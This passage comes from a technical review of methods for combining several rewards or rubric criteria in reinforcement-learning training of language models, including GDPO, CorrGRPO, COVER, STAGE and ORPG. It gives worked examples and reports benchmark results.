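|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter 1 | +1 | +1 | −4 | −0.67 |
| Letter 2 | −1 | −1 | +4 | +0.67 |

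The judge gets the sign of every score right, yet the letter that meets one criterion beats the letter that meets two. The paper explains such cases by splitting the difference between two rewards:

Rᵢ − Rⱼ = base signal + imbalance term + residual term
base signal = Δ̄ × (Sᵢ − Sⱼ) ÷ K
imbalance term = Σₖ (Δₖ − Δ̄)(Yᵢₖ − Yⱼₖ) ÷ K

Sᵢ is the number of criteria that attempt i meets, and Δ̄ is the average gain. For the two letters, the gains are 2, 2 and 8, so Δ̄ is 4. The base signal puts letter 1 ahead by 4 ÷ 3, or 1.33. The imbalance term is (−2 − 2 − 4) ÷ 3, or −2.67, which puts letter 2 ahead instead.

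The imbalance can also help when the better attempt is the one that meets the high-gain criteria. On PointRubric, the raw scores correctly ordered 99.00% of pairs when the imbalance term favoured the better attempt and 86.44% when it favoured the worse one.

### Why equalising the gains made the rankings worse

Subtracting aₖ from each score and dividing by Δₖ gives every criterion a gain of 1, but in the researchers' test this remedy reduced the share of groups that the reward ranked fully correctly from 75.30% to 70.26%. They tested it under ideal conditions, because they had the true labels it requires. A developer rarely has these labels during training.

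Dividing by the gain also rescales the residuals. If the judge's scores vary at random by about 1 point on every criterion, the division reduces this noise to about 0.125 on the criterion with a gain of 8, but only to about 0.5 on a criterion with a gain of 2. A low gain is often a sign that the criterion is vague or that the judge can't verify it, so the correction gives more influence to the judge's least reliable scores.

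#### Clipping the extreme scores

The paper's own remedy, Dual-Center Clipping, limits how much any one criterion can contribute but leaves the gains unequal. For each group of attempts, it pools the scores on all the criteria and sorts them. It then tries every way of splitting the list into a low cluster and a high cluster, and keeps the split for which the scores lie closest to their own cluster's median. It raises any score below the lower median to that median, and reduces any score above the upper median to that median. The reward is the average of the clipped scores, optionally weighted by the developer.

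The six scores of the two letters are −4, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 4. The best cut is in the middle, which gives medians of −1 and 1. After clipping, letter 1 has scores of 1, 1 and −1, with a mean of +0.33, and letter 2 has a mean of −0.33. The letters are now in the correct order, and the method used no labels.

The table gives the percentage of groups that each rule ranked fully correctly. RubricHub-6 is a second dataset, with 16 criteria per task and labels from a model.

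| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Pass or fail | Equal gains | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.30 | 31.41 | 70.26 | 77.22 |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.87 | 2.30 | 12.39 | 16.11 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.89 | 62.83 | 79.14 | 85.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 36.99 | 17.17 | 21.95 | 42.12 |

Pass-or-fail marks do badly here mostly because they produce ties, which count as errors when one attempt is truly better. Clipping improves on the raw scores in every row, but the gains on PointRubric are just eight and two groups out of 417. On a separate test portion of PointRubric, clipping did slightly worse than the raw scores with the stronger judge (81.00% against 81.57%). Replacing the weaker judge with the stronger one helped far more than any change of rule.

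Nearly all the benefit of clipping comes from the upper limit. Clipping only the high scores ranked 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly, while clipping at both ends ranked 1,007 correctly. So the usual problem is a single very high score that lifts a poor attempt above a better one.

The effect on training was larger. The researchers trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing tasks with 31 or 32 criteria each, three times per rule. On WritingBench, which scores writing from 10 to 100, the untrained model scored 43.3. Training on raw scores raised this to 45.8, on the judge's probabilities to 48.5, and on clipped scores to 52.2. The standard deviation between runs was below 0.5. The effect may be larger because GRPO uses the sizes of the rewards as well as their order, so an extreme score can distort the advantages even when a group is ranked correctly.

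Clipping only matters for graded scores. If a judge returns plain pass-or-fail marks, the two medians are 0 and 1, and clipping changes nothing.

### Weighting criteria by how well they separate attempts

Pass-or-fail marks also differ in how much they reveal about an attempt. Yazdani and colleagues use this in Rubric Response Theory, their adaptation of the statistics of exams. Each criterion j has a difficulty bⱼ and a discrimination aⱼ, and an attempt of quality z meets it with probability

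P = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. An attempt whose quality equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. High discrimination means that the chance rises steeply around that point, so the verdict says a lot about quality. The reward is the value of z that best explains the attempt's whole pattern of passes and failures, given a prior assumption that most attempts are near the average of 0.

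Suppose a rubric has one criterion of average difficulty (b = 0) and one hard criterion (b = 2), both with a discrimination of 1, and the prior has a standard deviation of 1. An attempt that meets only the average criterion gets a reward of about 0.4 and one that meets only the hard criterion gets about 0.6, whereas a sum with equal weights would give both the same reward.

A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the text of the task and the criterion, and it keeps learning from the verdicts on new attempts as the agent improves. Yazdani and colleagues compared this method, Rubric Response Theory, with two simpler ones. POW3R adjusts the developer's weights according to how much the verdicts differ between attempts, and DIVA weights each criterion by the variance of its scores. Averaged over four datasets, Qwen3.5-4B earned 73.8% of rubric points after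 training on an ordinary weighted sum, 73.1% with DIVA, 74.7% with POW3R and 75.5% with Rubric Response Theory.

These differences are small for results from single training runs. The new method's share of criteria met was 0.2 points below the weighted sum's on one other model and 0.1 points above it on another. The evidence for savings in judging is stronger. For each group of attempts, the method can select the criteria that would reveal most about them and send only those to the judge. With half the criteria judged, it scored within 0.1 points of an ordinary weighted sum with every criterion judged, and on two datasets each training step took about a quarter less time than with full judging.

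### Rescaling each attribute within the group

Even error-free scores can influence training unequally. GRPO adds the scores and divides by the standard deviation of the total, so an attribute with a wide range dominates both the total and its spread. *LightningRL* (2026), a paper on language models that write several tokens at once, describes a typical case in which an accuracy reward of −1 or 1 is combined with a finely graded reward for parallel writing. The accuracy reward outweighs the other, and many attempts in a group end up nearly tied.

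GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, changes the order of the steps. The name stands for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. It starts with each attribute on its own: within a group of attempts at the same task, it subtracts the attribute's mean and divides by the attribute's standard deviation. It then adds the results for each attempt, with weights wₖ if the developer has set any:

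combined advantage of attempt i = Σₖ wₖ (rᵢₖ − μₖ) ÷ σₖ

Last, the method subtracts the mean of these sums over the whole batch (every attempt at every task in one training step) and divides by their standard deviation. The rescaled scores within each group already add up to zero, so this step in effect divides every advantage by the same number. This step keeps the updates from growing as the developer adds attributes. Without it, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge.

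Here is the per-attribute step for the refund agent's attempts A to D, of which GRPO gave A and B an advantage of +1 and C and D an advantage of −1:

| Attempt | Gathered information | Used tools | Decided correctly | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.00 | +0.58 | −0.58 | +1.00 |
| B | −1.00 | +0.58 | +1.73 | +1.31 |
| C | +1.00 | −1.73 | −0.58 | −1.31 |
| D | −1.00 | +0.58 | −0.58 | −1.00 |

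(The table again uses the population standard deviation, as does *C-MORAL* (2026), a paper that applies GDPO to the design of molecules.)

B now ranks above A because only one attempt in four decided correctly, and rare successes count for more. If a share p of the group passes an attribute, then

a pass earns √((1 − p) ÷ p)
a failure earns −√(p ÷ (1 − p))

A pass earns 1.73 at p = ¼ and 1 at p = ½. Rare failures also count for more. C comes last because it is the only attempt that misused its tools.

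*BalCapRL* proves that attempts with equal totals can have different advantages under this kind of rescaling. But A's advantage is still positive, so the update reinforces its wrong answer. Rescaling changes the rate at which one attribute compensates for another but does not prevent it from compensating.

#### Scores that still cancel

Within a group, GDPO is a weighted sum in which attribute k has the weight wₖ ÷ σₖ. Unlike fixed weights, these change from group to group because σₖ does. When all the attributes have the same spread, the rescaling gives them all the same weight, and equal totals tie again.

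An attempt's advantages on different attributes can cancel under GDPO. In a group of two, if one attempt passes only the first attribute and the other passes only the second, the first gets +1 and −1, the second gets −1 and +1, and both total zero. The attempts (1,1,0), (0,1,1) and (1,0,1), which tie under GRPO, also tie under GDPO, because two-thirds of the group passes each attribute and every attempt gets 0.71 + 0.71 − 1.41 = 0. Advantages also cancel when three attempts score 1, 1 and 0 on one attribute and 0, 0 and 1 on another, because the two attributes are exact opposites and so have the same spread. Liu and colleagues use this last example, but write that GDPO would give the attempts non-zero advantages.

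The advantages also do not push each attribute independently in the right direction. Among attempts A to D, the average advantage is −0.15 for the two that gathered information and +0.15 for the two that did not, because those that gathered information happened to do worse on the other attributes. As with GRPO, only many more attempts can average out such accidents.

#### Small differences that become large

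Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges meaningless differences. Suppose a judge scores the politeness of four letters at 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the rescaled scores are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The 0.01 difference is probably noise, but it now has as much influence as a pass-or-fail test that half the group passes. The same weakness made equal gains harmful to the judge's rankings.

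*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) relies on the usual small constant added to the standard deviation to stabilise attributes that hardly vary. This works when all the scores are identical, because the rescaled scores are then exactly zero. It does little for the four letters, whose rescaled scores are still ±0.98 with a typical constant of 0.0001.

A related problem is that GRPO divides by the spread of the total, which can be very small when attributes offset each other. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances, which are negative when one score tends to rise as another falls. For attempts A to D, the variances add up to 0.625 and the covariances to −0.375, so the total has a variance of only 0.25. If two attributes nearly cancel, the division can turn noise into large advantages. Dividing each attribute by its own spread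 avoids this, but a noisy attribute then has to be monitored separately.

A developer who moves from GRPO to GDPO has to apply the attribute weights after rescaling. If a program multiplies an attribute by its weight before rescaling, the weight appears in both the numerator and the standard deviation and cancels out, so every attribute counts equally.

### What GDPO did for tool calls

The main experiment trained small Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 tool-calling examples, with the two rewards already described, for correctness (−3 to 3) and format (0 or 1). Liu and colleagues ran each method five times for 100 steps and tested the models on BFCL-v3, a benchmark of function calls. The averages for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, in per cent, were:

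| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy over several turns | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88 | 0.12 | 4.74 |
| GRPO | 30.18 | 2.04 | 76.33 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.26 | 1.47 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.81 | 2.50 | 80.66 |

With 3 billion parameters, GDPO's lead shrank to 1.7 points of accuracy (39.20% to 40.87%) and 0.6 points of format (81.64% to 82.23%).

Format fails completely in the third row, which is the clearest sign that scale matters. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to instability. A more specific but untested explanation is that format differences are worth at most 1 point, while correctness differences can reach 6. When all the attempts in a group make equally good calls and differ only in format, GRPO divides by the small spread and produces a full-sized update. Without the division, these groups have little influence compared with groups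 that differ in correctness.

The smaller model's accuracy over several turns never exceeded 2.5%, so this is evidence about making a correct call when asked, with hardly any bearing on agents that carry out long tasks.

The mathematics experiments used one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Across three models, GDPO scored 2.3 to 6.3 points higher than GRPO on AIME, the hardest of the five tests. Results were closer on the easier tests, and GRPO was ahead on some. On programming tasks with three rewards (tests passed, length and absence of errors), programs from the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors and its answers exceeded the length limit less often. Overall, GDPO usually balanced the attributes better but only sometimes raised the main score.

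Work on image generation also gives some support. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trained an image model on a reward model's graded preference score and on a pass-or-fail checklist of whether the image matched the request. Training on either reward alone lowered the other. Training on both with GDPO raised both, and it raised the checklist score more than training on the checklist alone did in the same number of steps. The two scores had quite different scales, and the paper reports that GDPO combined them more effectively than GRPO.

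### Changing the size of the update but not its balance

GDPO changes both the relative influence of the attributes within a group and how much each group contributes to the batch. GRPO rescales the total rewards in every group to the same spread. As a result, beating another attempt on two attributes gives no larger an advantage than beating it on one, whereas under GDPO the advantage is twice as large.

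Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, change only the size of each group's contribution. They keep GRPO's numerator, the attempt's total minus the group's mean, and replace the denominator:

advantage = (total − mean total) ÷ √(sum of all correlations between attributes)

The sum runs over every pair of attributes, including each attribute with itself. A correlation lies between −1 and 1 whatever the units, so an attribute with a wide range can't dominate the denominator. If several attributes rise and fall together, the denominator grows, which keeps the algorithm from counting nearly the same information several times.

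For attempts A to D, the correlations add up to 1.36 and the square root is 1.16, so A and B are still tied at +0.43, and C and D get −0.43. Hu and colleagues prove that their method changes the length of a group's update but never its direction. An attribute with a wide range therefore still dominates the choice between attempts in the same group.

They trained programming models on seven rewards, from correct syntax (weight 0.05) to passing every test (0.60). The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on four benchmarks:

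| Model size | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.84 | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5 billion | 32.48 | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3 billion | 41.93 | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7 billion | 47.64 | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

GDPO matched GRPO on the three smaller models and beat it by 1.6 points on the largest, where GRPO did slightly worse than no training. CorrGRPO beat both at every size. This suggests that giving small attributes more influence isn't the main source of improvement, because CorrGRPO doesn't give them any more influence within a group and still beat GDPO, which does.

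These results call for caution because the table has no error margins and GDPO's performance depends on how the weights are applied. If the GDPO runs added the rescaled scores without applying the weights again, correct syntax counted as much as passing every test. Hu and colleagues' general formula allows for either possibility. CorrGRPO also made advantages smaller overall, as it did for attempts A to D. Its models generally kept more randomness in their answers during training, which could help them explore. If the correlations were the same in every group, CorrGRPO would amount to Dr. GRPO (which doesn't divide by the standard deviation) with a constant factor. The main programming comparison doesn't include Dr. GRPO, so we can't tell from it how much the correlations themselves contribute.

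Two other results suggest that scale explains only part of the differences in performance. DAPO and CISPO, which change how training selects or limits updates but not how it combines rewards, averaged 50.68% and 50.30% on the largest model, well above GDPO. In a test where agents had to finish a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions, both rewards were 0 or 1 and had equal weights, so a difference in range can't explain CorrGRPO's gains over GRPO. On Agent Security Bench, CorrGRPO raised a joint measure of usefulness and security from 31.4% to 47.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 57.4% to 58.6% for Qwen3-8B. Hu and colleagues did not include GDPO in this comparison.

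Combining the two methods did not help. Replacing the last denominator in GDPO with one based on correlations lowered the average programming score from 48.88% to 48.21%. The per-attribute step already leaves little difference in scale to correct.

### A search agent that stopped learning

The most discouraging evidence comes from Verma (2026), *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs on one or a few GPUs. Verma trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. The reward had five parts: overlap between the answer and the reference, support from the sources, cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions. His best earlier version combined them into one number and used a gate to make credit for good behaviour depend on a correct answer.

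He then rescaled each part separately within the group, a method he also calls GDPO but distinguishes from NVIDIA's. None of the four versions beat the single number. The basic version failed, the second was unstable, the third ran out of memory at about step 213 without learning anything, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250.

Verma's diagnosis is that the parts of the reward were not independent. An agent that searches well gives better answers, but it also costs more. A small calculation shows how that can go wrong. Suppose the refund agent earns 1 for a correct decision and loses 0.01 for each tool call. One attempt decides correctly after eight calls, and another decides wrongly after two:

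| | Correct, eight calls | Wrong, two calls |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 | 0 − 0.02 = −0.02 |
| Decision, rescaled | +1 | −1 |
| Cost, rescaled | −1 | +1 |
| Sum after rescaling | 0 | 0 |

The plain sum strongly favours the correct attempt. After rescaling, the penalty for six extra calls cancels the reward for a correct decision. The penalty on calls was small because the developer meant it to be, and dividing by its spread removed that information. Applying the weights again after rescaling would restore it, but the developer would have to choose new values, because 0.01 per call no longer has the same effect.

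These runs are weak evidence that rescaling itself caused the failures. The book gives no stopping points for the first two versions, and the third hit a memory limit. The successful baseline also used Clip-Cov, a technique that restrains updates on the tokens that most reduce the variety of the agent's behaviour. Verma limits the conclusion to tasks like this one, whose rewards are related. The number of turns per attempt was a useful warning sign, since it rose sharply about 15 steps before the reward fell.

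### When to rescale

Per-attribute normalisation should help when the differences in scale are accidental. A reward model's score from −10 to 10 and a checker's mark of 0 or 1 have no common unit, and their ranges don't reflect which matters more. This was the case in the tool-calling and image experiments, and GDPO beat GRPO in both. Normalisation can also help when the ranges are the same. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GDPO's largest lead over GRPO came in mathematics, where both rewards were 0 or 1 but staying under the length limit was much easier than answering correctly. Rescaling does little when every attribute is a pass-or-fail mark with a similar success rate, because the spreads are then nearly equal.

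Rescaling is risky when a score's scale is deliberate, as with a small penalty for cost, or when a judge's scores hardly differ between attempts. A developer can check for the second problem before training by measuring each attribute's standard deviation within groups and comparing it with how much the judge's score changes when it scores the same attempt twice. If the two are similar, most of the variation that rescaling enlarges is noise.

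A gentler option is to divide each attribute by one fixed number, such as its typical spread over a few hundred groups from the untrained model, and then apply the weights. This removes accidental differences in units without turning a spread of 0.005 in one group into a full-sized difference. However, it loses the extra credit for rare successes, and the fixed numbers will go out of date as the agent improves.

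The refund agent's marks of 0 or 1 for gathering information, using tools and deciding are already in the same units. GDPO would still give extra credit for whichever skill is rare in a group, so it may be worth trying if correct decisions are scarce. If a reward model grades the letters on its own scale, that score should be rescaled before it is combined with the others. The penalty for extra tool calls can stay outside the rescaling, with a weight small enough that no plausible number of calls outweighs a correct decision.

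## Keeping easy skills from displacing hard ones during training

Even when two scores have the same scale and weight, an agent may improve quickly on one and slowly on the other. The refund agent can learn to write shorter letters with little practice, but it needs much more to decide difficult cases correctly. If learning the easy skill makes the hard one worse, the total reward can still rise. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call this interference. They say an attribute suffers from it when its score falls from its peak by more than random fluctuation and by more than 15% of its range, while another attribute improves.

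### How a rising total can lower one of its parts

Lu and Jiang analyse an idealised training step that raises the expected combined score as far as possible, minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The best such step changes the probability of each answer y as follows:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(η × s(y))

Here s(y) is the combined score and η is the step size. When η is small, this multiplies the probability of y by about 1 + η(s(y) − s̄), where s̄ is the average combined score. To find the effect on one attribute, multiply each answer's change in probability by its score r(y) on that attribute, then add over all answers:

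change in the average of r ≈ η × covariance of r and s

To first order, an attribute improves only if it covaries positively with the combined score among the answers the current policy produces, meaning that answers that do well on the attribute also tend to have high combined scores. PPO and GRPO clip their updates, which removes some terms, but this relationship still holds if clipping removes little.

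Suppose a policy gives two answers, each with probability 0.5. The first scores 1 on the attribute and 0.4 overall, and the second scores 0 on the attribute and 0.6 overall. The covariance is

0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0) × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.05

With a step size of 1, each step multiplies the odds of the second answer by e^0.2. The attribute's expected score falls from 0.5 to 0.45 in the first step, almost exactly as the law predicts, and to 1 ÷ (1 + e²), or about 0.12, after ten steps. Over the same ten steps, the expected combined score rises from 0.50 to 0.58.

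If the combined score is a weighted sum, the covariance splits into one term per attribute:

covariance of rₖ and s = wₖ × variance of rₖ + Σ wⱼ × covariance of rₖ and rⱼ (over the other attributes j)

The first term is never negative, so every attribute contributes to its own improvement. But a pass-or-fail attribute with success rate p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is small when successes are rare. Suppose the refund agent decides correctly in 5% of attempts, which gives a variance of 0.0475. Half of all attempts produce a short letter and half use few tool calls, but no correct attempt does either. Both attributes then have a covariance of −0.025 with correct decisions. With equal weights of 1, the sum is 0.0475 − 0.05 = −0.0025, so training makes correct decisions even rarer.

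### Nine algorithms and a falling accuracy

Lu and Jiang tested whether better algorithms prevent interference. In their main experiment, they trained small models on problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with three pass-or-fail rewards: one for a correct final answer, one for a clear layout, and one for an answer shorter than the average of all training answers so far. The layout reward is easy to earn, because a boxed answer and words such as "first" and "then" are enough. The length target falls as the model learns, because shorter answers lower the average.

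They compared nine ways of combining these objectives. Five combined the rewards, including a fixed sum with equal weights and a method that changes the weights during training. The other four computed a separate gradient (update direction) for each objective and combined the gradients. One of these, MGDA, looks for a direction that improves every objective at once.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy rose early and then fell under eight of the nine algorithms, while answers became shorter and clearer. The ninth, PAMA, never learned the task. In all eight cases, accuracy fell at least 10 percentage points from its peak, and it fell up to 42 points with MGDA. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, accuracy ended below its starting value of 48%. On Qwen3-1.7B, trained in the same way, only the fixed weighted sum caused interference between attributes. PAMA again failed to learn, and the other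 seven algorithms improved all three attributes.

Reinforcement learning can also be unstable with a single reward, so a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the other objectives caused it. To check, Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on each reward alone:

| Reward | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 1,020 |
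| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 113 |

Accuracy fell much less when it was the only reward, so most of the fall in the last row comes from training on all three rewards together. The moving length target may have made the problem worse than a fixed limit would have.

The difference between models persisted at larger sizes. Accuracy fell from 67% to 51% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 51% on Ministral-8B, while on Qwen3-8B it rose from 31% to 80% in one experiment and from 49% to 95% in another. Lu and Jiang suggest that training can stall near policies that favour easy objectives when a model assigns low probability to the best answers. Some quantities in this theory take too much computation to calculate for modern language models, so developers can't use it to predict which models will be affected.

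#### Declines that the law misses

The covariance law fits some of the results. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, one reward was for longer answers (up to 150 words) and another was for short ones. The reward for longer answers had a negative covariance with the total reward on 42% of training prompts, and its score fell by 0.04 during training.

Other declines came with positive covariances. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell although its covariance was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts. When a model learned to write programs, the share that passed their tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4%, although the average covariance was positive. Summaries that shrank to about four tokens lost most of their coverage, also with a positive average covariance. Lu and Jiang say these mismatches arise because the law describes only one update, but that explanation is incomplete, since the law applies again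 at every step. A long decline with positive covariances must involve something the law leaves out, such as the effects of larger steps or of shared parameters, which prevent a network's answers from changing independently. A negative covariance is therefore a useful warning, though skills can also decline without one.

### Raising the weight of a skill that falls behind

COVER, the method that Lu and Jiang propose, uses the covariance to adjust the weights. For each attribute, it keeps a running average c̄ of the covariance between the attribute's scores and the clipped advantages. The developer sets a target, and after each step the method computes

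shortfall = max(0, target − c̄)
log of the weight ← log of the weight + rate × shortfall

An attribute's weight rises while its covariance is below the target and otherwise stays the same, although its share of the total can shrink as other weights rise. With a positive target, COVER can raise the weight before the covariance turns negative.

With an accuracy target of 0.40, final accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 0.358 under the fixed sum to 0.435, and the drop from peak accuracy shrank from 0.149 to 0.101. Accuracy's share of the total weight grew from 33% to 74%. The conciseness score fell from 0.959 to 0.859, and answers grew from 116 to 189 tokens.

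The covariance signal may have contributed little to this result. Without intervention, the average covariance usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16, and targets in that range didn't help. With targets of 0.20 or more, the covariance never reached the target, so the weight on accuracy rose at every step. A schedule that kept increasing that weight without measuring covariance might have done as well. A developer who cared mostly about accuracy could also have used the fixed sum and stopped training near its peak accuracy of 0.507, which is higher than COVER's final value.

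COVER also worked less well in other settings:

- With GRPO in place of the unclipped algorithm used in the main experiments, it only matched the fixed sum on MATH-500, including on the two Qwen2.5 models whose accuracy fell.
- On Qwen2.5-7B, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.299 to 0.449, but targets of 0.20 or more didn't reliably prevent a collapse.
- On programming, it reduced the fall in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, at the cost of longer programs.
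- On summaries, it raised the weight on coverage at every step but too slowly to prevent the collapse.

An existing dynamic weighting method gave mixed results too. It computes a separate gradient for each objective to set the weights, which takes more computation than COVER. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, its final accuracy was 0.361, close to the fixed sum's 0.359, but on Qwen3-1.7B it avoided the interference that the fixed sum caused.

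### Rewarding the easy skill only when the hard one succeeds

All nine algorithms leave the rewards unchanged, so a short wrong answer still earns credit for being short. A gate removes that credit unless the answer is correct. Liu and colleagues, whose GDPO method rescales each attribute separately, compared adding a gate with lowering the weight on the length reward. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with the same mathematics rewards as before, one for a correct answer and an easier one for staying within 4,000 tokens. When they trained the smaller DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, it reached nearly the maximum length score within about 100 steps while its correctness dropped.

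Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed little. On AIME, the share of over-long answers moved by at most 1.3 percentage points, and going from 0.75 to 0.5 did not consistently raise it. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. The researchers then kept the weight at 1 but paid for brevity only when the answer was correct:

| Training | AIME accuracy (%) | Over-long answers (%) |
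|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO with the gate | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO with the gate | 57.7 | 12.3 |

Without the gate, both methods made the model less accurate than it was before training. GDPO with the gate made it more accurate and still removed most of the over-long answers. A developer with a strict length limit might reject the gate, since one answer in eight still exceeded the limit. The benefit was smaller on the other four tests, where adding the gate to GDPO changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points.

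The covariance law helps to explain why the gate is stronger than a modest change of weight. For a pass-or-fail attribute with success rate p, the covariance with the total is

p(1 − p) × (average total of passing attempts − average total of failing attempts)

Suppose half of all answers are correct, and 20% of the correct answers but 90% of the wrong ones are short enough. Under a plain sum, correct answers earn 1.2 on average and wrong ones earn 0.9, so the covariance is 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.075. With the gate, correct answers still earn 1.2 but wrong ones earn nothing, so the covariance is 0.30, four times as large. The covariance is positive under the plain sum too, so the law predicts slow progress in correctness but doesn't explain the early drop.

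Weights also became more useful once the gate was in place. As Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on the gated length reward from 1 to 0.25, the share of over-long answers rose steadily. A developer can therefore use a gate to set which of two skills takes priority, and then a weight to set how much the other matters.

### Introducing the objectives one at a time

A developer can delay some of the rewards instead of changing how they combine. *STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 15 criteria, including accuracy, creativity, helpfulness and ethical compliance. A language model scores each answer on all 15, but the reward includes only one of these scores when training begins.

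STAGE sets the order using a 50-step trial run with every criterion active. It treats a criterion as hard if its score improves little or varies a lot during this run, and it introduces the hardest criteria first. Creativity, reasoning quality and the handling of numbers were among the hardest. Helpfulness and ethical compliance were among the easiest, so STAGE introduced them last.

Before adding the next criterion, STAGE compares each active score with its best value in the current stage. The latest value must be close to that best, and the gaps over a recent window must add up to less than a set limit. If this doesn't happen within 100 steps, the next criterion enters anyway. Earlier criteria always stay in the reward. The test measures only stability, so a score can pass even if the model hasn't learned the skill. For example, a score stuck at zero passes because it never falls below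 its best value.

Within a stage, the weights depend on the scores of each answer:

weight of criterion i = exp(1 − rᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(1 − rⱼ)

If an answer scores 0.9 on one criterion and 0.1 on another, the weights are 0.31 and 0.69, respectively. Including the change in the weights, a small improvement in the lower score raises the reward about six times as much as an equal improvement in the higher one, which counters training's tendency to favor easy skills.

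Tong and colleagues report average scores over 16 benchmark columns. The last two columns below leave out two that come from OR-Bench, a benchmark of unnecessary refusals:

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3-8B | Qwen3-0.6B, other 14 | Llama3-8B, other 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria from the start | 39.3 | 57.6 | 40.7 | 59.4 |
| STAGE | 44.8 | 62.9 | 40.3 | 60.6 |

STAGE leads by more than five points on both models, but on the smaller one the whole lead comes from the two OR-Bench columns. Most of the improvement on these columns may not come from the stability tests. Training on all criteria from the start scored 54.3 and 5.5 on them, STAGE with the adaptive weights but without the stability tests scored 88.2 and 51.5, and the full method scored 89.0 and 63.9.

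The effect of the order is also uncertain. Adding the order from the trial run raised the average from 42.2 to 44.8, but each figure comes from one training run. Tong and colleagues did not try a random or reversed order with the rest of the method unchanged. They don't report how often the stability test, rather than the time limit, triggered the next stage.

In their comparison, two methods that trained on one objective at a time and dropped earlier ones lowered the smaller model's average from 32.8 to below 7. The researchers had adapted both methods to fit a shared budget, so the original versions may not show a drop of the same size. Keeping each objective in the reward once it has been added still seems like a sensible precaution.

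### Combining separate gradients

Weights and stages act before the algorithm computes an update. In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead compute a gradient for each of two objectives and then decide how to combine them. The method distinguishes compatible gradients from conflicting ones, where a small step along one gradient worsens the other objective.

When the gradients conflict, ORPG removes from each one the part that opposes the other. In the earlier example, information-gathering improves fastest in the direction (4, 1) and explanation in the direction (−2, 1). Their sum, (2, 2), makes explanation worse. After the correction, the two gradients become (1.2, 2.4) and about (−0.35, 1.41), and their sum, (0.85, 3.81), improves both skills. If one objective has priority, ORPG leaves its gradient alone and corrects only the other, which protects the main objective but doesn't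 guarantee progress on the other. With priority for information-gathering, the sum is (3.65, 2.41), which still makes explanation worse.

Even when the gradients are compatible, a long one can dominate a short one. If their lengths are 9 and 1, the first has nine times the influence on a plain sum. ORPG constructs an alternative from the square roots of the lengths, which reduces the ratio to 3 to 1, and mixes it with the plain sum. The alternative gets at most a quarter of the weight, and less when the gradients point in very different directions. ORPG then rescales the mixture to the length of the plain sum.

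Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to be both useful and harmless, with a reward model for each quality. Both scores below are averages over three datasets:

| Update | Useful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 |
| Plain sum of separate gradients | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| Correcting conflicts only | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| Rebalancing compatible gradients only | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| ORPG (both) | 5.589 | 6.904 |

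Nearly all the improvement over the plain sum came from rebalancing compatible gradients. Conflicts were rare, with none recorded in the runs without rebalancing, and ORPG corrected 6.5% of updates on average. Lu and Jiang also found that gradients rarely opposed each other in their experiments, even where accuracy fell. A developer who looks only for conflicting gradients can therefore miss interference. But the same reward models supplied both the training rewards and the final scores, so the table doesn't show that people would prefer ORPG's answers.

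In mathematics, the result depends less on how the gradients are combined. Average accuracy over five tests was 65.5% before training, 60.7% with GRPO, 66.0% with a plain sum of separate gradients and 66.7% with ORPG. The plain sum therefore achieved most of ORPG's gain over GRPO without ORPG's special rules. A likely reason is that Fang and colleagues compared lengths only among correct answers and gave wrong answers a length advantage of zero. This rule works much like the gate that Liu and colleagues used, and a developer could apply it without separate gradients.

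ORPG also needs more compute and memory than methods that work on rewards, because it computes and stores a full gradient for each objective. The default mathematics run took 175 GPU-hours for 100 steps, with about 60% of that spent on policy updates. The tested version handles two objectives. With more, a developer would need a rule for when some pairs conflict and others don't.

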